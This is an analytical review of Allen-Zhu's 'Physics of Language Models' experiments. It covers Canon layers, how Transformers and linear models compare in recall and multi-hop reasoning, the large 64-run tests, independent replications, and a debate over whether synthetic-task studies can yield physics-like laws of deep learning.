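Allen-Zhu argues that the gap in depth comes from errors the linear models make when they compress the text into memory or read it back, not from a shortage of memory. By his count, writing down all the arrows in a harder Depo problem with 75 items takes fewer than 1,700 bits, while the memory of a 12-layer Mamba2 model holds about 1.2 million numbers. Yet the linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two hops. Such errors compound, so a model that took each hop correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete four hops 81% of the time but 16 hops only 44% of the time.

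The 40% advantage in capacity may partly reflect faster learning. In Part 3.3, the gaps between several kinds of Transformer closed with more exposures. Allen-Zhu suggests that a recurrent memory makes associations easier to learn, but he doesn't test whether more exposures would also eliminate the advantage over Transformers.

Hidden depth matters less for a model that writes out its steps, as with the word problems in Part 2.1, because a 16-hop question then becomes 16 one-hop lookups. The linear models' unreliable lookups would still matter, since each written step depends on a lookup.

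### The check on web text

Allen-Zhu also trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu or SlimPajama, a cleaned web corpus. Most differences were too small to distinguish from the noise he had measured under the same conditions. Llama scored about the same with and without Canon layers, and most of the linear models with Canon layers were also indistinguishable.

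The larger effects remained visible. Llama without position encodings, the original GLA, and Mamba2 without its convolution did poorly, and all three improved clearly with Canon layers. Linear models were worse than Transformers at retrieving information from a passage. To test this, Allen-Zhu inserted five sentences such as "[name] was born in the year of 1987" into Wikipedia text and asked the models for one of the years. Transformers beat linear models even when the passage had 500 tokens or fewer, which agrees with the errors he found in Depo.

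The check could not test the difference in reasoning depth, because none of the models learned to take two steps. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and the model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Even when the prompt contained only these sentences, all the models scored between 30% and 36%, about the 33% expected from guessing among the three years.

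Allen-Zhu thinks that web corpora contain too few examples of this kind of reasoning, and that the synthetic tasks show how architectures will compare once training data improves. The check on web text neither supports nor contradicts that prediction. It is also at most weak evidence against Canon layers in Transformers, because noise could hide a real gain, and the larger runs of Part 4.2 did show one.

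### An earlier set of small tests

Other researchers had already used small synthetic tasks to choose architectures. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of tests that take only minutes of training. In the simplest, a model reads pairs of tokens and must recall the second token of a pair when the first appears again. Harder versions make each member of a pair several tokens long or put irrelevant tokens between the pairs. Other tests require a model to copy selected tokens in order, compress a sequence into the activations of one token, or memorise facts.

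They then trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured their perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. Architectures with higher accuracy on the small tests tended to reach lower perplexity for the same amount of computation, and the correlation was strongest among similar designs. This is much broader evidence of transfer than the check on web text in Part 4.1, but it concerns the average loss, which Allen-Zhu considers a poor guide to reasoning. He would also exclude tests of simple recall and copying as too shallow. A test can therefore predict the loss well without showing which architecture learns long chains of reasoning fastest.

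Both studies favour hybrid models, which combine attention with linear or convolutional layers. Poli and colleagues used their tests to help design hybrids with up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing designs for the same amount of computation, or about 0.3 bits less loss per token. Allen-Zhu left hybrids out of his comparison because their results would not show which component was responsible. He still recommends hybrids because attention is better at retrieving and chaining information from the prompt, while linear layers can compress long inputs with little computation.

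## Testing the small-scale predictions on models of up to 8 billion parameters

The web-text check in Part 4.1 was too noisy to distinguish most of the architectures. For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Most of the differences predicted from the small synthetic tasks then became visible, although they were modest. The largest predicted differences were in how many steps of reasoning a model can take, and these remained untested because almost no model learned to take two steps.

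### The 64 runs

All the models were trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, Nvidia's mixture of high-quality web pages and question-and-answer text written from those pages. Sixteen runs compare an ordinary Llama Transformer with LlamaCanon, which has Canon layers (weighted sums over neighbouring tokens) in all four positions and applies rotary encodings to only a quarter of the dimensions. These runs include models of 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens, and models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on two trillion. The other 48 runs compare three linear models, each with and without added Canon layers, at the same three sizes and one trillion tokens.

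The two models in a matched pair are trained on the same text in the same order and start from the same random seed, so they differ only in the Canon recipe. Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with other seeds. After a wider search for the best learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, he trained each model at two or three rates. A gain that appears at every rate is unlikely to come from one lucky setting, but this is a weaker check on chance than training with eight seeds, as in Part 4.1.

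The 64 runs took about 1.2 million processor-hours, or roughly $3 million at the price Allen-Zhu gives for an 8-billion-parameter run. His baselines are strong. The plain 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 62.6 on ten benchmarks, while Nvidia's own model of that size, trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, scored 60.1. LlamaCanon scored 63.6, slightly above the 63.2 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which had trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Canon layers added only one point, so LlamaCanon's score is mostly due to the data and the tuning. Meta's model also learned other languages and code, which these benchmarks barely test.

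The predictions are more convincing if they were made before the large runs. Part 4.1 dates from May 2025, and Allen-Zhu released the 16 Transformers on July 23 of that year. An 8-billion-parameter run takes about three days on 512 processors, so all the Transformer runs could have been done between those dates, but he doesn't say when they started.

For the linear models, it is less clear that the predictions came before the results. Allen-Zhu published those results by December 9, 2025, the same month he posted a version of Part 4.1 on arXiv. Before the final runs, he had spent about a million processor-hours developing his linear designs and making the comparison fair, and he had already seen how related models behaved on web text. The linear results are therefore not a blind test of the predictions.

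### Canon layers in Transformers

The table gives the average score over 13 tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, and the score on one of them, MMLU. Each score is the better result from two learning rates.

| Parameters and tokens | Average: Llama | Average: LlamaCanon | MMLU: Llama | MMLU: LlamaCanon | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |
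| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |

In each setting, the worse LlamaCanon run had a higher average than the better Llama run. LlamaCanon did better in all eight comparisons at equal learning rates. If Canon layers made no difference, the chance of eight independent comparisons all favouring them would be 1 in 256. These eight are not fully independent, because they share a seed and much of their data, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to chance.

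The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. During training, MMLU accuracy moved up and down by 2 to 3 points between one saved checkpoint and the next, more than the 1.8 points that separate the two final 8-billion-parameter models. Allen-Zhu therefore compared the whole training curves. If T is the number of tokens in the full run and t the number after which LlamaCanon first reached plain Llama's final MMLU accuracy, the saving is

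1 − t / T,

which gives the last column of the table.

This measure slightly favours LlamaCanon, because one checkpoint that reaches the target by chance is enough to count. Smoothing the curves removes most of this advantage. At 8 billion parameters, the saving stayed between 25.5% and 28.1%, so the bias there is small. At 1.3 billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the saving fell from 37% to as little as 21%. The estimate for 8 billion parameters is the most reliable, and the table can't show whether the saving grows or shrinks with model size.

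Canon layers slow each training step, so they save less computing time than tokens. With the 13% slowdown of the simple implementation in Part 4.1, using 28% fewer tokens shortens training by about 19%. Allen-Zhu has since merged the Canon layers with neighbouring operations, which cut the slowdown to between 2.1% and 3.3% on a 4-billion-parameter test model. With that slowdown, training would be about a quarter shorter.

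Allen-Zhu concludes that the web-text check in Part 4.1 missed this gain because it was not sensitive enough, which fits the new results. But Part 4.2 used better data as well as more tokens, and he says he can't tell which made the difference. We also can't tell how much of the gain comes from the Canon layers and how much from the reduced rotary encodings, because every large comparison of Transformers changed both.

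### A simpler linear model catches up

Part 4.1 predicted that GLA, the simplest of the three linear models, would match Gated DeltaNet (GDN) and beat Mamba2 once all three had Canon layers. To test this, Allen-Zhu first removed other differences between the models. By default, GLA's memory holds 256d numbers per block, GDN's 384d and Mamba2's 512d, where d is the number of activations per token. He set all three to 256d and gave them the same split of parameters and the same training batches.

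He also changed the output gate of GLA and GDN. The gate multiplies each number that the memory returns by a factor calculated from the current token. If h is the layer's input and o is what the memory returns, the new gate computes

o′ = norm(o) ⊙ σ(G₁G₂h + b),

where norm rescales o, σ is a simple non-linear function and b is a list of learned numbers. The original gate has one large matrix in place of G₁G₂, with 2d² parameters, a third of the recurrent layer. In the new version, G₂ reduces h to 16 numbers and G₁ expands them again, so the gate needs only 16 · (d + 2d) + 2d = 50d parameters. At 8 billion parameters, this reduces the gates from 1.07 billion parameters to 6.55 million, and Allen-Zhu gave the freed parameters to the rest of the layer. He calls the resulting models GLA5 and GDN2.

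All three linear models already contain a short convolution, so they do some local mixing even without Canon layers. Each table entry gives the score without Canon layers, then with them.

| Model | 1.3 billion: average | MMLU | 3 billion: average | MMLU | 8 billion: average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 44.8 → 50.6 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 53.7 → 56.9 | 67.6 → 68.0 | 61.3 → 63.0 |
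| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 47.2 → 50.2 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 56.5 → 58.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 63.1 → 64.0 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 45.4 → 43.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 53.5 → 55.7 | 67.3 → 67.2 | 61.6 → 61.6 |

At every size, GLA5 with Canon layers came within 0.3 points of GDN2's average and beat Mamba2. On MMLU, however, GDN2 led GLA5 by about a point at both 3 and 8 billion parameters.

GLA5 beat an altered version of Mamba2. The standard Mamba2 has two recurrent layers per block and no feed-forward layer. Allen-Zhu replaced one recurrent layer with a feed-forward layer to align it with the other models, so the result doesn't show that GLA5 would beat the Mamba2 that developers normally use. Canon layers lowered the MMLU accuracy of one Mamba2 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, by 2 to 3 points throughout the second half of training, which Allen-Zhu accepts as a real loss.

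As in Part 4.1, he infers that the extra machinery in GDN and Mamba2 mainly mixes neighbouring tokens. GLA5's gain supports this, since at every size it was at least as large as the lead GDN2 had held. He also notes that with Canon layers, the training losses of GLA5 and GDN2 nearly coincide, down to their small rises and falls. The matching rises and falls are weak evidence, because the two models read identical batches and any model's loss rises when a batch is hard to predict. The losses also settle at the same level, which they did not do without Canon layers, and this is stronger evidence. Even so, two mechanisms can produce equal scores on these benchmarks while working differently inside the model.

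### Recalling a birth year from the prompt

With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 also scored slightly higher than LlamaCanon on the 13-test average at every size. Most of those tests depend on knowledge the model stored during training. To measure how well the models use information in the prompt, Allen-Zhu repeated the test from Part 4.1 in which five sentences give people's birth years and the model must state one of the years. He mixed the five sentences with unrelated Wikipedia text and asked 1,000 questions at each length.

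| Unrelated tokens | Transformers | Linear models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 72% to 98% |
| 2,000 | above 97% at 8 billion parameters | at most 73.3% at any size |
| 4,000 | 94.6% for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaCanon | at most 50.2% at 8 billion parameters |

All the models could answer without the extra text, so the linear models could process the question and failed only when other text came in between. Lack of practice with long inputs doesn't explain this, since 2,000 tokens is well within the length of text that every model trained on. The smaller linear models had trained on sequences three or four times as long as those the Transformers trained on. As with Depo, memory size doesn't explain the failure either, since at 8 billion parameters the memory holds about a million numbers in each of the 32 blocks. Allen-Zhu can't say whether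 the models fail when they store the information or when they read it back, and he doesn't rule out that much longer training would help.

The test is a reasonable measure of recall, but the question always asks about the first of the five people, whose birth year is furthest from the end of the prompt. That probably makes it harder for a model whose memory fades with each token, so accuracy might be higher for people mentioned later.

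Widely used tests can miss the weakness. In one, the model must find the number in a sentence such as "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: 7392041" hidden in a long text. With about 500 tokens of text, all 24 models in the comparison scored at least 99.4%. Allen-Zhu attributes this to the sentence standing out sharply from its surroundings, which gives the model a strong signal to keep it, whereas a birth year looks like ordinary text. A test in which models answer questions about a natural passage they have just read agreed with the birth-year results, with the plain Llama beating every linear model of its size.

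Allen-Zhu suggests that this is why hybrid models keep some attention layers. He didn't test it, but he cites earlier runs at 8 billion parameters in which adding attention to Mamba2 made it better at looking up entries in a phone book.

### Questions that need two steps

The two-hop test also comes from Part 4.1. In it, a model has to use a statement that two people were born in the same year. The prompt is seven short sentences long, and guessing is right 33.3% of the time.

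With no unrelated text, every model except the two 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored within 5 points of guessing. Those two reached about 50%, but lost most of this advantage with 500 tokens of unrelated text. With 1,000 questions, scores typically vary by about 1.5 points by chance, so 50% is a real improvement over guessing, though far from reliable. Allen-Zhu reports, without giving scores, that hybrids didn't solve the problem either. Neither did other wordings or facts other than birth years.

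Like the synthetic tasks, the test allows no written steps, and it covers only base models of this size and training. Much larger models, such as GPT-4 in Part 3.2, can combine information from a prompt without written steps.

### The predictions one by one

Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from the synthetic tasks that he could compare with the large runs.

| Finding on synthetic tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Up to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens | Status |
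|---|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched pair | Held |
| With Canon layers, partial rotary encodings work better on texts longer than those in training | Visible | Visible, but always combined with Canon layers | Held, with causes not separated |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Visible in the training loss, but not in all scores | Partly held |
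| GLA with Canon layers matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Matched, but within the noise | Matched on average, and beat the altered Mamba2 | Held on average |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Improvement at 1 to 3 billion parameters | Rests on unreported runs |
| Linear models retrieve poorly from the prompt | A gap, but less convincing | A clear gap at every size | Held |
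| Linear models learn questions with several steps more slowly than Transformers | Not visible | Not visible | Untested |

In the birth-year test with 5,000 unrelated tokens, the text was longer than the 4,096 tokens the Transformers had trained on. Plain Llama was right at most 2.6% of the time, and LlamaCanon 26.7% to 70.2% of the time, depending on its size. Allen-Zhu thinks both parts of the recipe contributed.

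He marks the predicted order of gains among linear models as confirmed at every size, but the test scores don't fully support this. At 3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the 13-test average by 1.2 points for both Mamba2 and GLA5, and by 0.5 for GDN2. The order does hold for the training loss, where Canon layers helped GLA5 most and Mamba2 least at every size and learning rate.

The claim about output gates has the weakest support. Allen-Zhu says GLA5 and GDN2 were stronger than the originals, first on the synthetic tasks and then in partial training runs on web text, but he published neither set of results. The 64 runs include only the new gates, so they can't be used to check the improvement.

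The last row concerns the most important difference between Transformers and linear models on the synthetic tasks. The large runs could neither confirm nor refute it, because nearly all the models guessed. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers did better than the linear models, as predicted, but with so few models this is only weak evidence. The large runs also neither confirmed nor refuted Canon layers' biggest gain on the synthetic tasks, a two- to fourfold increase in Transformers' reasoning depth. They did confirm that Canon layers help, with gains of a point or two on benchmarks that mostly measure knowledge.

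As in Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu treats the missing differences as a weakness of pretraining on web text. Under this interpretation, a "not visible" result never counts against a prediction. Only results from models that learn the skill from natural text, with or without some added examples, could count against one.

Allen-Zhu designed the synthetic tasks, proposed Canon layers and ran the large test, so outside checks matter more than usual. He published the code, training recipes and results for all 64 runs, and anyone can rerun the tests on the 16 Transformers. He did not have clearance to release the 48 linear models, so other researchers would have to retrain them.

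### The advice to add reasoning examples early

Allen-Zhu concludes from the two-hop failures that developers should include simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, well before the first trillion tokens. Many developers save most of their explicit reasoning data for mid-training or later. He thinks pretraining should start preparing a model's activations for reasoning while the model is still acquiring knowledge, so that later training doesn't have to reshape them. The examples could be real or generated, and harder material such as competition mathematics could come later.

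None of the 64 runs tests this, because all used the same data without added two-hop examples. Allen-Zhu relies on Parts 2.2 and 3.2, where short fine-tuning failed to teach models to correct mistakes or to compare stored facts without writing them down. Full fine-tuning did teach correction in Part 2.2, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining, so Allen-Zhu regards it as continued pretraining. These results support his warning against leaving such skills to a short final stage, but they don't show that teaching them in the first half of pretraining works better than in the second.

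A direct experiment would train two copies of a model on the same two-hop examples, spreading them throughout pretraining for one copy and concentrating them at the end for the other. Both copies would probably learn something, since small Transformers in the synthetic experiments answered many-hop questions when their training text contained enough of them.

### Trials and adoption by others

There is still little independent evidence for Canon layers. *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) cites Part 4.1 among the works that found short convolutions useful in some settings, and tests a variant in which the weights of the sum depend on the text. In models with 150 million to 2 billion parameters, this variant consistently beat Transformers both with and without ordinary short convolutions. The result supports giving Transformers a lightweight way to mix neighbouring tokens,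 but the layer differs from Allen-Zhu's.

The only direct trial is at hobby scale. Forgather's *Canon Layer Experiments*, from the documentation of an open-source project, compares models with 4 million parameters trained on simple stories. Adding Canon layers in all four positions lowered the loss on new text from 1.30 to 1.23 but slowed training. Forgather's follow-up, *Custom Canon (Canon-A + NoPE + QK-Norm)*, reports that a single Canon layer on the queries, keys and values did best of all combinations, with a loss of 1.215. This differs from Part 4.1, where the other positions mattered, though such a small model may not need them.

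Two much larger open models now use similar layers. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026. Each of its layers has four short convolutions, applied to the keys, the values, the attention output and the feed-forward output, as Raschka describes in *inkling architecture benchmark notes*. Like Canon layers, each convolution covers the current token and the three before it. In *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), Hugging Face gives much the same reason for using them as Allen-Zhu does, that they free the rest of the model from handling local information.

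According to Allen-Zhu, Marin 535B, an open mixture-of-experts model, has convolutions on the keys and on the same two outputs. Both models therefore go beyond the older practice of placing a convolution only inside the attention or recurrent layer. But models used short convolutions before Canon layers, and neither Raschka nor Hugging Face traces Inkling's design to Part 4.1.

Inkling's performance does not show that the convolutions work. Raschka points out that the release has no experiment that isolates their effect. Inkling's developers introduced the convolutions together with a learned measure of distance, which replaces rotary encodings, and an unusual normalisation step after the embedding layer.

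## What the experiments share, and what they can and cannot show

Most of the evidence for Canon layers comes from the person who designed them. Independent support for the other experiments varies a lot. The table compares the main ones and gives the size of the largest model the researchers trained from scratch on synthetic text.

| Experiment | Synthetic data | Main claim | Largest model (parameters) | Repeated by another group? | Evidence from natural data |
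|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Strings from artificial grammars | GPT-style models learn nested structure and store its tree | 86 million | Not directly; others used different grammars | Probes find approximate parse trees in BERT-like models |
| Part 2.1 | Generated word problems | Models work out which quantities they need before writing | About 200 million | No known repeat | None for planning; Qwen2.5 models under-use their depth |
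| Part 2.2 | Word problems with corrected mistakes | Mistakes with corrections in pretraining raise accuracy | About 100 million | No known repeat | Indirect: reasoning examples in mid-training help |
| Part 3.1 | Invented biographies | Models can recite facts they read in one wording but not answer questions about them | 1 billion | Yes, Zhang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues found an exception | A smaller gap in Llama-2 on new Wikipedia articles |
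| Part 3.2 | Invented biographies | Models can't search backwards, and compare facts poorly unless they write them down | 682 million | Yes for backward search, Berglund and colleagues | GPT-4 failed at both; GPT-5 has a small gap in backward search |
| Part 3.3 | Invented biographies | Models store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter | 500 million | Not directly; Morris and colleagues found 3.6 bits on random strings | None for the constant |
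| *How do language models learn facts?* | Invented biographies | Learning stalls before models link facts to people | 400 million | In part, Wang and colleagues | No clear stall in OLMo |
| Part 4.1 | Five artificial tasks | Canon layers improve most architectures, and Transformers reason more deeply than linear models | About 100 million | Only a trial with 4 million parameters | Gains for Transformers up to 8 billion parameters; depth untested |

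Outside support is strongest for the results on stored facts. Other groups can test these with little compute by inventing some facts and fine-tuning an existing model on them. Checking the claims about word problems and capacity takes much more compute because it requires training many models from scratch.

Peer review can't replace such checks, since reviewers rarely rerun experiments. By Allen-Zhu's account, an ICML reviewer rejected Part 4.1 because its results were "too surprising to be true", but NeurIPS later accepted it. The comment, as he reports it, doesn't point out a flaw. He invites sceptical readers to try Canon layers themselves, and the code is public, so another group could settle whether the results hold by repeating the five tasks at their original size.

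### What full control makes possible

Researchers who control the training text can trace a result to its cause. In Part 3.1, Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the wording and order of the biographies, so those changes must explain the rise in accuracy. The gains from rewritten web pages, by contrast, have several possible causes.

Control over the data also guarantees that the test questions are new, but not that they differ much from the training text. Davis, the critic of Part 2.1, compares a model that solves its longer test problems to a classifier that learns to tell cats from toasters and then can tell dogs from blenders. Dogs and blenders are new to the classifier, but telling them apart requires nearly the same skill.

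Another advantage is that researchers can measure abilities in small models. Allen-Zhu notes that one architecture may score 90% on a synthetic task and another 5%, a far larger gap than ordinary benchmarks usually show. Synthetic runs also need much less computation. Allen-Zhu estimates that 10,000 to 100,000 of them could be done with the computing time used for the 64 runs in Part 4.2.

Davis grants that if a small Transformer can do something in these experiments, a large language model might be able to do it too. A failure is less informative, because the model might only need more training.

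Allen-Zhu warns against relying too heavily on what an architecture can do in principle, since training may never find the right parameters. He writes in Part 4.2 that "existence is cheap; learnability is everything." The same warning applies to his own positive results, because a model that learns 16-hop questions from plentiful clean examples may never learn them from web text.

### What the experiments assume

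Most of the experiments assume that researchers can study one skill at a time. Allen-Zhu says the five tasks of Part 4.1 cover non-overlapping skills, and trains models on each task separately. In an ordinary language model, skills compete for parameters, as biographies and web text did in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

Skills may also depend on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which builds simple mathematical models of learning, describes two earlier approaches. One represents skills as a dependency graph with a best order for learning them, and the other treats skills as independent but occurring at different frequencies. Experiments on isolated tasks can't show which description fits web pretraining better.

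The experiments also assume that a model sees each fact many times. In the main series, each biography appears 100 to 1,000 times during training. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Candès, Band and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fail to learn facts that appear fewer than 1,000 times in a corpus. If so, much of the knowledge on the web is too rare for the most favourable results of Part 3.3 to apply. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu shows the model every biography equally often to avoid the effects of rare outliers and junk text, both common on the web.

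Synthetic corpora also mix easy and hard examples in an unusually helpful way. The training questions in Depo, the task that tests reasoning depth, cover every length from one hop to the maximum. Allen-Zhu explains that a model trained without two-hop examples may learn three-hop questions only after very long training, and at an unpredictable time. The results therefore predict which architecture will learn faster from text that teaches a skill step by step, which web text may not do.

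Davis argues that a Transformer trained only on generated word problems is not a language model at all, because training text shapes a model's behaviour at least as much as architecture does. He says its abilities are hardly closer to GPT-2's than were those of the k-gram models of the 1990s, which predicted a word from the few words before it.

The biography experiments suggest that a model's abilities depend on its training text, since the same network succeeded with some texts and failed with others. Results from synthetic text may therefore not apply to models trained on ordinary text. This concern is weaker for comparisons between architectures, because every model is trained on the same text, and several of those comparisons held up in Part 4.2. It is stronger for claims about how a commercial model solves a word problem, since nobody has checked the planning result in such a model.

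### Universal laws and measured constants

The stated aim of the series is to find laws that hold for all language models. In the abstract of the published Part 3.3 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li write that models "can and only can" store 2 bits per parameter. In their conference slides, they call this "a universal law" and list separate laws for insufficient training, for quantised and mixture-of-experts models, and for text of mixed quality.

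That wording is too strong, because the measured value falls with fewer exposures, with 4-bit parameters and, for useful facts, with junk text. We can write the result as

stored bits ≈ R · P,

where P is the number of parameters and R is the capacity ratio under given conditions. The experiments support the proportionality well, since R stayed close to 2 for models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and for several kinds of synthetic text. But R itself is not a constant.

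Such a result can still be a useful law. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, lists Ohm's law among the simple empirical laws of physics that deep learning should imitate. Under Ohm's law, the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage. The resistance depends on the material and changes with temperature, so engineers look it up or measure it. Similarly, to use the capacity ratio for a web-trained model, someone would have to measure R for web text, which nobody has done in a comparable way.

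The qualitative findings hold more widely than the numerical constants. For example, models trained on natural text also have trouble with backward search and benefit from writing facts down.

The size of these effects varies greatly, and some findings have exceptions, such as the rote-learned facts that Wu and colleagues made extractable. The narrower version of Part 3.1's finding, that a model can extract a fact if training has linked it to whatever the question mentions, covers that exception. But using this version to predict anything about a new corpus requires probing or further tests.

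The claim of universality is mostly about architectures, and many of the results hold across GPT-2, Llama and Mistral designs. Most of the variation in the results comes from the training text, so a pattern that holds for every architecture on one kind of corpus may fail for all of them on another.

### When a missing difference counts as evidence

A synthetic result that doesn't replicate on web text may be wrong or irrelevant, or the web-text test may be too insensitive to detect it. Allen-Zhu argues that when two architectures score within a point of each other, researchers should often conclude that the experiment can't distinguish them, not that they are equally good.

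A simple calculation supports him. Suppose chance makes the score of a single run vary with standard deviation σ, and researchers train n models of each of two designs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For a true gain of δ points to equal two standard errors, they need

n = 8σ²/δ²

runs of each design. The spread of 2 to 4 points among the eight seeds in Part 4.1 corresponds to a σ of roughly 0.7 to 1.4. Detecting a gain of 1 point on such a benchmark would therefore take about 4 to 16 runs of each design. An average over many benchmarks is less noisy and would need fewer.

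The smaller runs in Part 4.1 could therefore easily have missed the gain of about one point from Canon layers in Part 4.2. Allen-Zhu says the earlier result was not evidence against Canon layers, but it was evidence against a large gain on those benchmarks.

The same argument can be used to defend a wrong prediction. Allen-Zhu applies it to optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. New optimizers had been reported to save 29% to 50% of training compared with the standard one, AdamW. A study he cites found that one class of them saved at most 9% against well-tuned baselines, and that the advantage shrank as models grew. It attributes much of the earlier gain to poor tuning of the baselines. Allen-Zhu suggests a further reason, that benchmarks for larger models may mostly measure skills that models learn equally well with any reasonable optimizer. Similar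 scores are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show whether he is right. Researchers would need a test on which the optimizers differ.

Allen-Zhu also changed his view of which experiments to trust during the work. He began by treating web-text training as the ground truth for the synthetic tasks, but concluded that the synthetic tasks were closer to the ground truth for telling architectures apart. They are more sensitive to differences between architectures, but a clear difference on Depo shows only that one architecture learns Depo faster. Researchers still have to test on natural data whether this matters for a model that writes, answers questions or programs.

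Allen-Zhu also uses the evidence unevenly in Part 4.1. He counts agreement with known behaviour, such as Mamba2's strength in knowledge and weakness in reasoning, as support for the synthetic tasks, but when web text shows no difference, he blames the test. Each judgement is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that only a clear difference in the opposite direction could count against the tasks.

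Allen-Zhu concluded from his synthetic tests on linear models that Canon layers with residual connections never hurt performance. However, the smallest Mamba2 model in Part 4.2 lost MMLU accuracy with these layers. This is one model on one benchmark, but it is a counterexample to his claim.

There is still no evidence on how the models compare at multi-step reasoning, because almost all of them were guessing on the two-hop test. A useful comparison needs a test that some models pass and others fail.

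Researchers could create that situation by adding two- and three-hop questions to a web corpus until some models learn them. They would train Transformers and linear models on the same text, all with Canon layers and several random seeds each. Based on the synthetic results, Transformers should learn the longer questions sooner. If the linear models learned them just as quickly, and the experiment had enough runs to detect a gap of the predicted size, that would count against the prediction. So would finding that a plain Transformer learned long questions as quickly as one with Canon layers.

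If no model learned the added questions, the comparison between architectures would remain unsettled, but the failure would cast doubt on Allen-Zhu's explanation that the models lack suitable examples. Researchers would have to decide in advance how many examples and how much training should be enough, so that they could not blame the test afterwards.

### The physics comparison and its critics

Simon and colleagues give the fullest recent case for a science of deep learning modelled on physics. They point out that researchers know the architecture, the data, the training objective and the parameter update rule, and can record every parameter at every step. Few other sciences can observe their subject so completely. They see complexity as the obstacle and propose dealing with it as physicists do, by solving simplified cases, looking for simple empirical laws and describing large systems by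 a few averages. Their simplified cases include networks without non-linear functions, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator (an idealised spring) and the hydrogen atom.

Simon and colleagues call the future theory "learning mechanics" and want it to make quantitative predictions that experiments can test, and to state where it breaks down. *Physics of Language Models* partly meets these standards. Part 4.1 predicted a gain for Transformers that larger runs confirmed, and Part 3.3 contains a counting argument and a measured ratio. But most of the results are accuracies on particular tasks, without a formula that predicts them from the training procedure, which is where Simon and colleagues want the theory to start.

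The two programmes also differ in where they expect to find regularities. Simon and colleagues note that common patterns have appeared more often as models have grown and developers have adopted similar methods. They expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted settings and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic models. The synthetic experiments are small and handcrafted, so a theory that fits large models well might not explain their results, and those results might not carry over to large models.

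Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, and they compare mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained network, to biology. In these terms, the probing in Parts 1, 2.1 and 3.1 is mostly like biology, because it examines what particular networks have stored.

In *Quick Paper Review*, an online response to Simon and colleagues, the reviewer doubts that the theory will be useful. The reviewer argues that most of the research has explained known effects, and that its main practical result is a set of rules for adjusting training settings as models grow. The engineers the reviewer spoke to had not found even these rules useful for language models. The criticism applies less to *Physics of Language Models*, which has produced Canon layers and concrete advice about training text.

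In the discussion below the review, the reviewer makes a good argument for simplified experiments. The reviewer says that toy models of superposition, which are tiny networks that store more features than they have dimensions, have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory. The mathematics was simple, but the models led to sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's activations into interpretable parts. At least one leading AI company uses variants of the method in production. This suggests that a small artificial system can reveal something useful about large models without first yielding a law.

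A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* replies that the theory's difficulty in explaining leading models is a sign that researchers need a better theory of data. Experiments that vary the text while keeping the network fixed are a way to develop one. The commenter also compares model properties to those of matter, where almost any substance can behave like a gas but a solid's fracture strength depends on the particular sample. On the evidence so far, the proportionality between stored facts and parameters could be a general property like gas behavior, while the number of bits per parameter is more like fracture strength.

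Davis anticipates the reply that his criticism of Part 2.1 misses the point because physicists also study idealised systems. He answers that an idealised study has no reason to use word problems. Most researchers who study word problems are interested in how a system handles language and knowledge of the world, which Part 2.1 deliberately leaves out. He says he would not have written his critique if the paper had been presented as a study of arithmetic constraints modulo 23. He cites Part 1, which uses abstract grammars, as an example of the idealised approach done properly.

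Part 4.1 comes close to what Davis asked for and avoids his objection to the wording, since it doesn't claim that its Brevo and Mano tasks resemble grade-school mathematics. His doubt about whether the results extend to large language models still applies.

The comparison with physics is also incomplete. Physicists can correct the prediction for an idealised falling ball by adding air resistance, whereas no such correction exists for moving from a synthetic corpus to web text. The junk-text experiment in Part 3.3 comes closest, because it adds one disturbance and measures the effect. But its junk resembles the useful text too closely for a developer to estimate from the result how much a real mixture of encyclopedia articles and product pages would reduce the knowledge a model can store.
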